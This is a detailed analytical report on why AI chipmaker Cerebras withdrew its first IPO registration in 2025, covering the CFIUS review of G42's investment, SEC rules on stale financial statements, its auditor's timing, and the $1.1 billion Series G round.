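The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, and an investor can gain it through votes, board seats or contracts. An investor that holds 10% or less of the votes and intends to stay passive normally falls outside this test. Since 2020 CFIUS has also been able to review smaller investments in certain sensitive businesses, including makers of critical technology. It can do so if the investor gets a board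 seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a role in important decisions about the technology.

An investor without votes cannot elect directors or help outvote the founders, so it is harder to argue that it controls the company. It could still have influence through a large contract or a right to see technical information, so voting rights alone do not settle the question.

Many companies notify CFIUS voluntarily because the committee normally cannot reopen a case once it has completed a review without objecting. If they don't notify it, the committee could examine the deal after the investor has paid. Once the committee has accepted a notice, the review and any further investigation normally take up to 90 days in total. The notice about G42 stayed open for about eight months.

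### Why G42 worried US officials

US authorities were concerned that Middle Eastern companies could give China access to advanced American AI technology, according to a December 2025 Reuters story by Wang. They paid particular attention to G42 because of its past links with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. CFIUS considered those links even though G42 had agreed to cut them and sell its Chinese investments, the business newsletter EnterpriseAM reported.

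Some American politicians and companies had welcomed G42's change of direction. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, said in 2024 that he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*, a republished CNBC story. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. But CFIUS did not have to assume that a promise to cut ties had removed the risk.

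Technology could leak through G42 in two ways. As a customer, G42 might let others use the machines it bought, and as a shareholder it might learn how Cerebras designs them. The Commerce Department controls exports of the machines, while CFIUS reviews foreign investments. The two risks were hard to separate because G42 was both a prospective shareholder and the source of most of Cerebras's revenue.

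### How much of Cerebras was G42 buying?

G42 already had a small stake in Cerebras, having bought about 1% for $40 million in 2021 through an affiliate, according to Semafor. That price fits Cerebras's valuation of about $4 billion in a funding round that year, which Reuters mentioned in an October 2024 story reposted by the online broker XM.

The purchase that CFIUS reviewed was much larger. A G42 affiliate agreed in May 2024 to buy 22,851,296 preferred shares for $335 million, or $14.66 each, according to the notes to the accounts in Cerebras's final prospectus (Cerebras, 2026). Either side could end the agreement if the sale had not closed by 15 April 2025.

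Reuters reported that the new shares would give G42 "more than 5%" of Cerebras. But Cerebras had about 136 million common and preferred shares outstanding at the end of 2024, so the new shares would have made up about 14% of the enlarged total, before counting employees' stock options. As first agreed, the shares came with voting rights, which would have put G42 above the 10% limit for passive investors.

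G42 also received an option to buy more shares at 17.5% below their market value at the time. It could use the option only if it bought between $500 million and $5 billion of additional products and services from Cerebras. Because spending more as a customer could let G42 own more of the company, CFIUS had a reason to look at the sales contracts as well as the shares.

### From the voluntary notice to the clearance

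Cerebras and G42 filed a joint voluntary notice with CFIUS in July 2024, the month after Cerebras submitted its first draft S-1. Because the company was preparing its IPO and its largest foreign investment at the same time, a delay to one could easily delay the other.

In September the companies changed the deal so that G42 would buy non-voting shares with otherwise identical rights. They argued that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a sale of non-voting securities and asked to withdraw the notice. Withdrawing it required CFIUS's active consent, unlike withdrawing an S-1. The request was still pending when Cerebras published its S-1 on 30 September.

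The argument about jurisdiction was reasonable but not conclusive. G42 would have had no votes, but it would still have been a large shareholder with a contract to buy $1.43 billion of products and services. Under the terms in the 2026 prospectus, non-voting shares become voting shares when the holder transfers them, with some exceptions. If the same terms had applied to G42, a buyer of its shares could have voted them.

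Reuters reported on 8 October 2024 that Cerebras would probably postpone the IPO because of the review. Edwards (2024) summarised that story for the trade news site GovConWire and wrote that the offering had been scheduled for mid-October. The company could not have started its roadshow before then, so mid-October may have been the planned start of marketing rather than the first day of trading.

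Nearly six months later, Cerebras was still waiting for the review to be resolved. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025) relayed a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that the White House had not yet appointed an assistant Treasury secretary for investment security, the official who oversees CFIUS. The committee's staff had the authority to approve the deal, but they reportedly considered it politically risky because of G42. Job cuts across the federal government may have made them more cautious.

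The vacancy can explain only part of the delay, because the companies asked to withdraw their notice in September 2024, about four months before the Trump administration took office on 20 January 2025. SiliconANGLE pointed out that G42's links to China had been a problem before the election.

CFIUS granted the request on 27 March, two days after that article. Cerebras announced the decision on 31 March and said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). Feldman thanked President Trump, G42 and the leaders of the United Arab Emirates in a LinkedIn post.

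### What Cerebras and G42 gave up

Cerebras and most news organisations called the outcome "clearance", and CNBC reported that Cerebras could now sell shares to G42. But Cerebras later said that CFIUS had allowed it to withdraw the notice based on two changes that the companies had agreed to in principle in the first quarter of 2025.

The companies would remove G42 from the existing share agreement, which also covered other investors, and sign a separate agreement for non-voting shares if G42 went ahead with the share purchase. They would also remove the price and volume commitments from their May 2024 contract, under which G42 had promised to buy the $1.43 billion of products and services.

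These concessions suggest that the switch to non-voting shares had not been enough for CFIUS. The companies made that switch in September, but the committee let them withdraw the notice only after they also agreed to loosen their commercial ties. Cerebras did not explain why the sales commitments mattered to the committee. One possible reason is that a fixed commitment from such a large customer gives the customer influence over a supplier, even if it holds no voting shares.

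CFIUS had agreed to stop reviewing the notice but had not approved the purchase. Parties that withdraw a notice do not get the protection against a later review that a completed review provides, so CFIUS could in principle have looked at the deal again if G42 had bought the shares. The risk may have been small, since the companies had just negotiated the terms with CFIUS, but it was another reason for G42 to hesitate.

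The outcome was still very useful for the IPO. CFIUS does not approve IPOs, and the SEC could legally have declared the S-1 effective while the review was open, but Cerebras would then have had to ask the public for money without knowing whether G42 would be allowed to invest $335 million. Cerebras had also warned in *Risk Factors* that, if the US government blocked the purchase, it would have to try to agree with G42 on a "suitable economic solution" that gave G42 a similar financial result. The companies had not discussed what that might be, so investors could not have estimated its cost.

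### Exports and sales after the review

After the review ended, Cerebras still needed Commerce Department licences to send machines to the United Arab Emirates. Its licence for G42 covered the CS-2, a model it had stopped selling by September 2024.

In 2024 export rules were a fairly distant problem for Cerebras, because G42 was keeping its machines in the United States. By December 2025 Cerebras planned to install up to 40 megawatts of computing power in Abu Dhabi, according to Semafor, so the rules had become more important to its business. US policy was still changing after the IPO, as *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reported in July. There is no sign that a licence decision prompted the October 2025 withdrawal.

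The end of the review did not reduce Cerebras's dependence on G42 either. It arguably made that dependence riskier, because G42 remained the largest source of revenue while the companies agreed to remove G42's commitment to buy fixed amounts. They later terminated the May 2024 contract, but Cerebras did not give the termination date in its account of the review.

In October 2025, the old prospectus still described a $1.43 billion commitment that the companies had agreed to remove in March. This was a more serious problem than old revenue figures, and it supports Cerebras's claim that the document was out of date. The company did not mention the change when it explained the withdrawal.

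### How the share purchase ended

G42 never bought the $335 million of shares. The two companies would have had to sign a new agreement and complete the sale by 15 April 2025, only 19 days after CFIUS granted the request, and they did not sign one. In August 2025 Cerebras and its investors restated the old share agreement without G42, which also ended G42's option to buy more shares at a discount.

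Cerebras did not say why the purchase failed. Price is an unlikely reason, because G42 would have paid less than half of what the shares were worth by then. Cerebras recorded this discount in its accounts as a "forward contract liability", the accounting cost of a promise to sell shares later for less than their current value.

Suppose a company agrees to sell an investor 100 shares a year from now at their current value of $10 each. The promise costs the company nothing at first. By the end of the year the shares are worth $25 each, so the investor can pay $1,000 for shares worth $2,500. The company records a $1,500 liability and an equal loss, although it has not paid anyone. If the investor buys the shares, the company removes the liability and adds the $1,500 to the recorded value of the new shares. If the deal lapses, the company removes the liability and records a $1,500 gain.

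Cerebras had agreed to sell its shares to G42 at $14.66 each, and it valued them at $30.56 each at the end of 2024. The difference of $15.90 a share, multiplied by 22,851,296 shares, gives the $363.3 million liability in the accounts for that date.

Other investors had signed up for shares at the same $14.66 price, but they faced no such delay. One of them completed its purchase in September 2024, when the shares were worth $27.02, so Cerebras removed $37.9 million of liability. The figures match a purchase of about 3.1 million shares by Alpha Wave, an investment firm that already owned part of the company.

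Cerebras cancelled its liability to G42 because the purchase had not closed by 15 April 2025, and the balance was zero at the end of the year. Cancelling it added $363.3 million to reported profit for 2025 but brought in no cash.

The purchase missed its deadline more than five months before the withdrawal on 3 October, and the companies removed G42 from the share agreement at least a month before the withdrawal. The failed purchase therefore cannot have been an unresolved obstacle that week. It was another reason to rewrite the prospectus, though, because investors reading the 2024 version would expect G42 to receive almost 23 million shares.

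G42 lost the chance to buy shares for $335 million that would have been worth about $4.2 billion at the IPO price of $185. The lapse helped the other shareholders because Cerebras did not have to issue a large block of shares cheaply. In September 2025 it sold shares to private investors at $36.23, about two and a half times the price it had promised G42.

### Why was G42 missing from the list of investors?

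On 19 December 2025 Wang reported that Cerebras was about to file for an IPO again and that the new filing no longer listed G42 among its investors. The information came from one unnamed person, and Reuters could not learn why G42 was no longer listed. Cerebras declined to comment, and G42 did not immediately respond.

Semafor described this three days later as a "divestment", which implies that G42 had sold its stake. The Reuters report doesn't go that far, since G42 could have dropped off a list without selling anything. A prospectus names the shareholders who own more than 5% of the company's stock and describes the company's large transactions with them. G42's stake of about 1%, from 2021, was below that threshold, but its planned purchase would have taken it above it. Once the purchase had lapsed, Cerebras no longer had to include G42 in those disclosures, even if G42 still held its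 original shares.

The final prospectus is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Its chapters on related-party transactions and principal stockholders do not name G42, but they leave out most small shareholders, so they do not show whether G42 had kept or sold the shares it bought in 2021.

G42 did become a shareholder in its own right soon after the Reuters story. In December 2025 Cerebras gave it a warrant to buy 1,857,516 non-voting shares at one cent each, and G42 used it in full in January 2026. The warrant was valid for only five days, so Cerebras must have issued it near the end of December, after Reuters published its story. The shares cost G42 less than $19,000 and made up about 1% of Cerebras's stock in March 2026.

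Cerebras valued the warrant at $152.4 million and treated it as a customer incentive. It will deduct that amount from its G42 revenue as it earns that revenue, which could take until October 2031. This makes the warrant similar to a discount on future purchases. The warrant might also have compensated G42 for the lost share purchase, as the "economic solution" in the 2024 prospectus would have done, but Cerebras did not describe it that way, and the prospectus clause applied only if the government had prevented the purchase.

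Cerebras also kept financial ties to Abu Dhabi through other investors, though G42 no longer had a right to buy a large stake. Entities linked to Alpha Wave owned 6.4% of the company before the IPO. The general partner of the Alpha Wave fund with the largest holding is a joint venture with Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

### Did the review lead to the withdrawal?

The dates are strong evidence that the review did not directly cause the withdrawal. CFIUS ended the review 190 days before Cerebras withdrew the S-1. In May 2025, after both the review and the share purchase had ended, Feldman said he still hoped to list that year. If the review had been the only obstacle, Cerebras could have updated its prospectus in the spring and gone ahead with the IPO.

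The main published evidence for a closer link between the review and the withdrawal is Semafor's remark about scrutiny from US regulators. Semafor relied on Reuters for its account of the IPO delay, but Wang's Reuters story connects the review with the earlier postponement, not the withdrawal. Semafor probably merged the two events. Officials may have raised new concerns in private, but neither news organisation reported that they had.

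The review helps explain why the first IPO attempt failed. CFIUS granted Cerebras's request 178 days after the company published its S-1, and by then the accounts in the filing, which ran to June 2024, were almost nine months old. If CFIUS had agreed in October 2024, Cerebras might have been able to sell shares that autumn with only modest changes to the original prospectus.

The delay also changed what Cerebras had to tell investors. In September 2024 it could describe a large planned investment by G42 and a contract for $1.43 billion of sales. A year later the investment had lapsed and the companies had agreed to remove the sales commitment. An amendment would have disclosed the concessions to CFIUS immediately, whereas a confidential draft let Cerebras keep them private until shortly before the next IPO. This may have influenced its decision to withdraw, though Cerebras has never said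 so.

None of this explains the six months between the end of the review and the withdrawal. Cerebras needed nothing more from CFIUS during that time, but it still did not publish an updated prospectus.

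## Were the accounts ready for an IPO in 2025?

Cerebras's filings suggest that it did not have the audited 2024 accounts it needed for an IPO until its auditor signed the report on them on 18 September 2025. SEC rules had required those accounts for an IPO since mid-February. Their absence would therefore have kept Cerebras from selling shares for almost six months after the national security review ended on 27 March. Cerebras has not given late accounts as a reason for the withdrawal, which came 15 days after the auditor signed.

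### How old can the accounts be?

The main limits on the age of a company's accounts are in Rule 3-12 of Regulation S-X, the SEC's rules on financial statements, which FindLaw reproduces. Lawyers and accountants call accounts past the limit "stale". Deloitte's *2.4 Financial Statement Periods Presented* explains that the accounts must be recent enough each time the company files a version of the registration statement, and again when the registration takes effect.

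The age of a company's accounts is measured from the date of its latest balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes on a particular day. According to the SEC staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), that date can usually be no more than 134 days before an IPO registration takes effect. A company therefore has about six weeks after each quarter ends to replace the previous quarter's accounts.

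The rule is different for third-quarter accounts, which a company can use until the 45th day after its financial year ends (14 February for a calendar-year company). After that, it needs audited accounts for the full year. This is usually the hardest deadline to meet, because an annual audit takes much longer than preparing quarterly accounts, which can be unaudited.

A deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next business day. If a company misses the deadline, its S-1 stays on file but cannot take effect until the company adds newer accounts. With limited exceptions, SEC staff also will not start reviewing a filing whose accounts are already too old.

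Underwriters have a similar limit. Before a sale, they ask the company's auditor for a "comfort letter", in which the auditor states, among other things, whether it has noticed signs of trouble since the latest accounts. Auditing standards allow that assurance only within 134 days of the end of the last period the auditor has audited or reviewed, so the practical deadline can come a few days before the SEC's.

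### The deadlines Cerebras faced

The table applies the SEC's limits to Cerebras, whose financial year ends on 31 December.

| Latest accounts in the S-1 | Last day they could support the IPO | Cerebras's position on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2024, unaudited | 12 November 2024 | National security review still open |
| 30 September 2024, unaudited | 14 February 2025 | National security review still open |
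| 31 December 2024, audited | 14 May 2025 | Review over, audit report not signed |
| 31 March 2025, unaudited | 12 August 2025 | Audit report on 2024 still not signed |
| 30 June 2025, unaudited | 12 November 2025 | Audit report signed, S-1 withdrawn |
| 30 September 2025, unaudited | 17 February 2026 | New draft submitted confidentially |
| 31 December 2025, audited | 14 May 2026 | Final prospectus issued the day before |

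The 134th day after 30 June is 11 November, which is Veterans Day, so that deadline moved to 12 November in both years. In 2026 the February deadline fell on a Saturday and the following Monday was a holiday, so the deadline moved to Tuesday 17 February.

The dates for 2025 match Winston & Strawn's *2025 Staleness Calendar* (2024). The February deadline applied to Cerebras because it was a first-time filer and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), lost $485 million in 2024. Cerebras was an emerging growth company, and the calendar lists 31 March as the deadline for such companies to use their third-quarter accounts, but the later date is only for companies that already report regularly to the SEC and meet a test of profitability.

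The rule also requires the latest audited balance sheet to be no more than one year and 45 days old when the registration takes effect, as Cherry Bekaert's *2024 SEC Filing Deadlines and Financial Statement Staleness Dates* explains. The latest one in Cerebras's S-1 was for 31 December 2023, so it also expired on 14 February 2025.

When Cerebras withdrew its S-1, the newest accounts in it were 460 days old, more than three times the limit. For almost 11 months, they had been too old to support a sale. In this narrow sense, Cerebras was right to call the filing stale.

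To sell shares that autumn, Cerebras would have had to amend the S-1 to include audited accounts for 2023 and 2024, a balance sheet for 30 June 2025, and unaudited results for the first halves of 2024 and 2025. The old S-1 already contained the 2023 accounts and the results for the first half of 2024. Cerebras still needed to add the rest, and from 3 October it had only 40 days before the June 2025 accounts expired.

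The same limits affected the second attempt. In early 2026, ION Analytics' *Cerebras works toward 2Q IPO launch as business scaled significantly* cited an unnamed source who expected the February deadline to slow IPOs generally until early or mid-March. Cerebras later sold its shares using 2025 accounts that were 133 days old. If it had waited two more days, it would have had to add results for the first quarter of 2026.

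### When did the auditor finish?

The accounting firm BDO audited Cerebras from 2020 to 2025. Its report on the 2024 accounts, which Cerebras included in the 2026 prospectus, is dated 18 September 2025. An auditor normally dates a report when it has gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, so the date is a fairly good guide to when the audit ended.

BDO signed this report 261 days after the end of the financial year. According to Cerebras's August 2024 draft (Cerebras, 2024), BDO signed the previous report, which covered 2022 and 2023, on 17 June 2024. That was 169 days after the year's end and the same day that Cerebras submitted its first draft S-1. Both audits were slow by the standards of listed companies. Small or newly listed companies have 90 days to file their annual reports, and larger ones have less.

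A later audit is unsurprising, because there was much more to check for 2024. Cerebras's total assets grew from $225.5 million to $1.11 billion during the year. Customers' deposits, which the balance sheet for the end of 2023 had not listed separately, reached $640.3 million. Restricted cash, which a company can spend only for agreed purposes, rose from $19,000 to $361.8 million. BDO also had to check the $363.3 million liability for the shares promised to G42, which depended on an estimate of what a private company's shares were worth.

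### Weaknesses in accounting and IT controls

Cerebras had already warned that it might struggle to produce accounts on time. In the *Risk Factors* section of its 2024 S-1, it disclosed two material weaknesses, which are flaws in financial controls that could let a significant misstatement go undetected. Both applied to the 2022 and 2023 accounts.

One was that Cerebras had too few staff with the accounting expertise to review account reconciliations on time and apply US accounting rules correctly in several areas, including revenue, inventory and the administration of its shares. In a reconciliation, an accountant compares two sets of records, such as the company's ledger and its bank statements, and explains any differences.

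Mistakes in these areas could have changed Cerebras's results considerably. For example, if a customer paid $50 million in November for machines that Cerebras delivered in January, the payment would become revenue in January. An accountant who overlooked the delivery date could record it in the wrong year, and $50 million was more than half of Cerebras's revenue in 2023.

The other weakness was in the controls over its computer systems, including segregation of duties, which means dividing work so that no one person can both complete and conceal a transaction. For example, an employee who can add a supplier, approve its invoice and edit the payment record could hide a mistake or a theft.

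Cerebras wrote that it had hired more accounting and finance staff and begun adding controls. It could not consider the weaknesses fixed until those controls had worked long enough and passed testing.

The company described the same two weaknesses in the 2026 prospectus, in its account of its dealings with BDO from the start of 2023 to 10 November 2025. That passage does not date the weaknesses separately, so they may have been fixed before the period ended. But they probably still existed in early 2025, when work on the 2024 audit would normally have been under way.

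Accounts can be correct despite a material weakness. BDO expressed no reservations about the 2023 and 2024 accounts in its reports, although it did not give an opinion on the controls. When a company's own checks are unreliable, its auditor can test more transactions directly, but this takes time. The weaknesses are therefore a plausible cause of the late audit, though Cerebras has not linked the two.

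They did not legally prevent an IPO either. Cerebras had disclosed them in its first public S-1 and still planned to sell shares. It did not expect to begin formal annual assessments of its controls until its second annual report as a public company.

### Why did Cerebras change auditors?

Cerebras dismissed BDO on 10 November 2025, about five weeks after the withdrawal, and then hired KPMG to audit the 2025 accounts. Its board's audit committee approved the change. Cerebras did not give a reason in the prospectus.

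A company that changes auditors before an IPO has to disclose any serious disagreement with the old auditor about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, even if they later resolved it. Cerebras reported none. It asked BDO to tell the SEC in a letter whether it agreed with this description, and filed the letter, dated 22 December 2025, with the new S-1.

Cerebras also wrote that, before changing auditors, it had not consulted KPMG about how to account for particular transactions or what opinion KPMG might give. Companies have to disclose such consultations because they can be a sign of "opinion shopping", or looking for an auditor who will accept a treatment that the current one rejects, but there is no sign that Cerebras did this.

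A more ordinary explanation is that Cerebras wanted a larger auditor for a larger IPO. KPMG, unlike BDO, is one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, which audit most large US companies. Cerebras may also have wanted a faster audit. KPMG signed its audit report for 2025 on 31 March 2026, 90 days after the year ended.

The change suggests that by November Cerebras was no longer trying to list within weeks, because a new auditor needs time to learn a company's business and systems. It doesn't show what the company was planning on 3 October.

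### Did late accounts keep Cerebras from listing?

The national security review ended 190 days before Cerebras withdrew its registration. For the first 175 of those days, Cerebras had no signed audit report on 2024 that is known to have met the SEC's requirements. The company's filings show no other formal obstacle in that period. The missing audit could also explain why Cerebras did not amend its prospectus in those months, since any up-to-date amendment after mid-February would have needed the 2024 audit.

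BDO might have completed a separate audit of 2024 earlier in the year, under the standards for private companies, for Cerebras's investors or lenders. Its report on 2022 and 2023 cited both general US auditing standards and those of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, while its report on 2024 cited only the PCAOB's. If there was an earlier audit, September is only when Cerebras had a version suitable for an IPO, and it might have been able to get that version sooner if it had asked. But a private-company audit would not have been enough for the S-1.

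BDO could also have signed a suitable report before September and later reissued it with a new date, but this seems less likely. Auditors usually keep the original date when they reissue a report, or add a second date for the part they updated, and BDO's report has only one date. Still, Cerebras may have revised the 2024 accounts, and BDO may then have redated the whole report.

The most serious objection is that the late audit may have been a result of the IPO's delay, not its cause. Cerebras could have let the audit run into September if it had decided in the spring to wait, perhaps to rewrite its account of G42 or to show more growth in inference. BDO had signed its previous report on the day Cerebras needed it for the first draft, which suggests that the company's plans influenced the timing. The report on the 2024 accounts also came 12 days before Cerebras announced its $1.1 billion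 private round, and investors putting in that much money might well have asked for audited accounts.

Feldman said in May that he hoped to list in 2025, which counts somewhat against this objection because it gave him good reason to want the audit quickly. But a report signed in September would still have allowed a listing late in the year.

Letters between Cerebras and SEC staff might help settle the question, because they could show whether the staff had challenged the company's accounting. The SEC normally publishes such letters some weeks after it finishes a review. But press coverage of the withdrawal does not cite any letters or mention an accounting dispute with the agency.

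Cerebras therefore very likely could not have listed between April and mid-September 2025, whether or not it wanted to. It is less certain that late accounts were the reason. They explain those months better than the national security review, which was over by then, but the evidence for this explanation is mostly dates.

Accounting problems are a weaker explanation for the withdrawal itself, because the main one had just been resolved when the 2024 audit was signed. Cerebras still had to finish its accounts for the first half of 2025, amend the S-1, answer any SEC comments and market the shares by 12 November. The schedule was tight even before the government shutdown began on 1 October. If Cerebras missed that date in November, it would need third-quarter accounts, and after mid-February it would also need another full audit. An amendment filed in October might therefore have made new accounts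 and an unflattering G42 figure public without leading to a sale before those accounts expired.

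## Did the $1.1 billion private round replace the IPO?

The private round, Series G, raised more money than outside analysts had expected from the first IPO attempt. Cerebras was spending heavily in 2025 and did not have the accounts it needed to list until late September. The round made an IPO much less urgent, but Cerebras kept preparing for one and still needed a listing for other reasons.

### Who bought the shares?

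Cerebras announced that Fidelity Management & Research and Atreides Management led the round. The new investors included Tiger Global, Valor Equity Partners and 1789 Capital, and the existing investors Altimeter, Alpha Wave and Benchmark bought more shares. The $8.1 billion valuation was "post-money", meaning that it included the $1.1 billion raised, so the investors valued the company at $7.0 billion before the round.

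Fidelity supplied $700 million of the $1.1 billion, according to Cerebras's final prospectus, while Alpha Wave paid $45 million and Benchmark $25 million. Other investors supplied the remaining $330 million. Fidelity's holding in March 2026 equals what it bought in this round and the next one, so it probably owned no Cerebras shares before the Series G. This round made it the largest shareholder, with about 11%.

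Fidelity's funds mostly own shares in listed companies. Fidelity divided its Cerebras shares among 40 funds and accounts, including Contrafund, a large mutual fund. Investors in a US mutual fund can take their money out on any business day, so the fund can keep no more than 15% of its assets in investments that are hard to sell. The managers of such a fund have a good reason to want Cerebras to list eventually.

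Such investors can also make a later IPO easier. They have already studied the company and might place large orders, and the price they paid gives other buyers a reference point. But Cerebras has not disclosed any promise by the Series G investors to buy in the IPO, and they may already have owned as many shares as they wanted. The price they paid can also become a problem, because an IPO below it would look like a failure.

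### What did Cerebras give up?

Cerebras sold 13.6% of the company in the round ($1.1 billion divided by the $8.1 billion valuation). On the balance sheet, the number of preferred shares, the class that private investors hold, rose from 82,899,159 at the end of 2024 to 113,258,716 a year later. Dividing $1.1 billion by the 30,359,557 new shares gives $36.23 per share, which matches the price of $36.2324 in the final prospectus's chapter on related-party transactions.

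The 13.6% is slightly misleading. At $36.23 a share, a valuation of $8.1 billion implies about 224 million shares, but only about 171 million were outstanding at the end of 2025. Most of the difference is stock options and share awards that employees had not yet turned into shares. The new shares made up almost 18% of those outstanding.

The Series G shares also came with a protection that IPO buyers do not get. If another company bought Cerebras, the Series G investors could recover their investment before common shareholders received anything. For example, if the buyer paid $4 billion, a 13.6% stake would be worth about $540 million, but the investors could choose to take their $1.1 billion instead. They would lose this right in an IPO that raised at least $500 million, because their shares would convert to common stock. Public investors might therefore have paid somewhat less than $36.23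 for shares without the protection.

Fees and other costs came to $16.7 million, or 1.5% of the money raised. Selling the shares before their price rose cost Cerebras more. It sold private shares at $89.02 in early 2026, and at the IPO price of $185 the Series G shares were worth $5.6 billion. But Cerebras could not have counted on those prices in September 2025, before it had signed its largest contract, with OpenAI.

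### Did Cerebras need the money?

Cerebras published balance sheets for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, but not for the days around the withdrawal. The "free to spend" row below is the sum of the two rows above it.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and cash equivalents | $220.2 million | $701.7 million |
| Investments, mainly US government debt | $116.9 million | $406.5 million |
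| Free to spend | $337.2 million | $1,108.2 million |
| Restricted cash | $361.8 million | $228.7 million |
| Customer deposits (a liability) | $640.3 million | $354.5 million |

Most of the restricted cash was money that customers had paid in advance. At the end of 2024, this cash covered little more than half of the customer deposits. Cerebras had either spent the rest on parts and suppliers or kept it with its other cash. It still owed customers machines they had already paid for, so its financial position was weaker than $337.2 million of unrestricted cash suggests.

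Customers' advance payments largely financed Cerebras in 2024, when its operations brought in $452.0 million in cash. In 2025 revenue rose 76%, but operations used $10.0 million in cash, partly because Cerebras was delivering machines that customers had already paid for. Customer deposits fell by $285.9 million that year.

Cerebras spent $382.7 million on property and equipment, up from $23.4 million in 2024. Most of it went on systems for its cloud service. According to Newsio, Feldman told CNBC that manufacturing capacity had grown eightfold in 18 months and would grow another fourfold in the next six to eight months. He said it was good practice not to miss large opportunities "for lack of capital".

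The Series G raised $1,083.3 million after costs. Without it, the same spending would have left Cerebras with only about $25 million available to spend at the end of 2025. This estimate is rough, since Cerebras would probably have spent less without the round, but it suggests that the company could not have expanded at this pace for long without new funding.

An IPO could have provided that funding, but probably not in time, given how late the 2024 audit finished. A private sale did not need an SEC review or a roadshow.

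The $1.1 billion round was over a third more than the $800 million that Renaissance Capital had estimated Cerebras would raise in its first attempt at an IPO. But that estimate dates from 2024, and by late 2025 the company was larger and might have tried to raise more.

### Did the round remove the need to list?

CNBC wrote on the day of the announcement that Cerebras had "bought itself more time to stay private". Feldman denied that week that the company preferred private money to a listing and told Reuters that it still planned an IPO (Nellis, 2025, *AI chip firm Cerebras raises $1.1 billion, adds Trump-linked 1789 Capital*).

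These statements are weak evidence on their own, because employees and investors were waiting for a chance to sell their shares and Feldman had good reason to say the IPO was still coming. Cerebras's later actions are more convincing. It submitted a new draft S-1 in December, and by the end of the year it had recorded $0.9 million of costs for a planned IPO. In January 2026 it was in talks to raise about $1 billion more privately, but a person familiar with the matter said it still intended to list, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras in Discussions to Raise Funds at $22 Billion Valuation* (2026). The IPO in May raised $6.4 billion, almost six times as much as the Series G.

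Cerebras also seems to have treated the first IPO attempt as over in its accounts long before it withdrew the registration. A company normally records the costs of a coming IPO as an asset and later deducts them from the money it raises. If it gives up the offering, it has to count them as an expense. Cerebras paid some of these costs in 2024 but had none on its balance sheet at the end of that year, so it had probably written them off by then.

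Private money could not easily replace a listing for employees, who had few other ways to turn their equity into cash. At the end of 2025, they held rights to about 15.2 million shares that they could receive only after an event such as an IPO. They also held options on another 28.4 million.

In October 2025, the month it withdrew its IPO registration, Cerebras offered to buy up to $100 million of shares and options from some employees at the Series G price. By December it had spent $70.7 million on about 2.2 million of them, roughly a twentieth of what employees held in options and share awards. The offer reduced the pressure to list quickly. It also suggests that management did not expect an IPO within weeks, since an IPO would soon have given employees a market price.

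The $1.1 billion round helps explain why Cerebras was willing to give up its place in the SEC's process, since a delay of several months would not leave it short of money. But having enough money to wait was not a reason to withdraw, because Cerebras could also have waited with the old S-1 on file.

### Did Cerebras fear weak demand?

The IPO market was good when Cerebras withdrew. It had recovered from a slowdown earlier in the year, which Reuters attributed to uncertainty about trade policy, and investors were enthusiastic about AI-related shares.

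Cerebras did not have audited 2024 accounts in early April, so it could not have listed then even in a better market. The earlier market slowdown could still have affected its plans for the spring, since President Trump announced broad tariffs on 2 April, six days after the national security review of G42's investment ended.

AI companies were also raising plenty of private money. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in September that it had raised $13 billion. Cerebras called its own round "over subscribed", meaning that investors wanted more shares than it was selling, but did not say how many more.

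The share price suggests solid demand, but less excitement than the headlines implied. News reports noted that Cerebras's valuation had doubled from about $4 billion in 2021, but the price per share rose only 31%, from $27.74 in the 2021 round to $36.23. The valuation grew faster because it included the new money and because the company had issued many more shares and options. The new price was 19% above Cerebras's own estimate of what its preferred shares were worth at the end of 2024.

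Even in a strong market, public investors might have wanted a discount for a business that got 85% of its 2024 revenue from G42, and Cerebras might have expected a better price once it had more customers. There is no direct evidence that it made this calculation, and little support for the claim that it feared weak demand. Cerebras had not held a roadshow or collected orders, so a visibly failed offering was not the reason it withdrew.

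### Selling shares privately with an S-1 on file

In the United States, a company must register every sale of its shares unless an exemption applies. Private rounds usually rely on the exemption for sales that do not involve a public offering. In its most common form, this exemption bars the company from advertising the shares or seeking buyers among the general public.

A published S-1 creates a difficulty for a private round because anyone can read it. If a fund manager learned about Cerebras from the S-1, called the company and bought shares in the round, the SEC could argue that Cerebras had advertised the shares publicly and that the private-offering exemption did not apply. Buyers might then be able to demand their money back.

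The SEC's Rule 152 allows a company to keep the two offerings separate. The company must reasonably believe either that it did not find its private buyers through public advertising or that it had a substantial relationship with them before the private offering began. Cerebras seems to have been well placed to show this, because three of the named investors already owned shares. Feldman also told Reuters that a former Citigroup banker had led 1789 Capital's investment, and that "it was somebody we knew", Nellis reported. Citigroup and Barclays arranged the private sale and had also been due to manage the first IPO, so Cerebras may have needed to check that they had not found private buyers through their work on the IPO.

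Rules against fraud also apply to private sales, so Cerebras could not legally mislead the Series G investors about important facts, such as the lapse of G42's share purchase and the agreement to drop its sales commitment. The outdated S-1 still on public file contradicted facts these investors needed to know, though this was not necessarily unlawful, since nobody could buy shares under it. The round made the S-1 even less accurate, because the S-1 did not mention the company's new largest shareholder.

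The private sale did not require Cerebras to withdraw its IPO registration. Under an older SEC rule for abandoned offerings, a company could protect a private sale by first withdrawing its S-1 and then waiting 30 days. Cerebras instead announced the private sale on Tuesday and withdrew its S-1 on Friday.

Part of the sale may still have been unfinished. Cerebras announced the "completion" of the round on 30 September, but the final prospectus describes several closings (the dates on which investors pay and receive their shares) that continued into October. Withdrawing the S-1 might have reassured lawyers about any remaining closings, although the investors had probably committed to buy in September.

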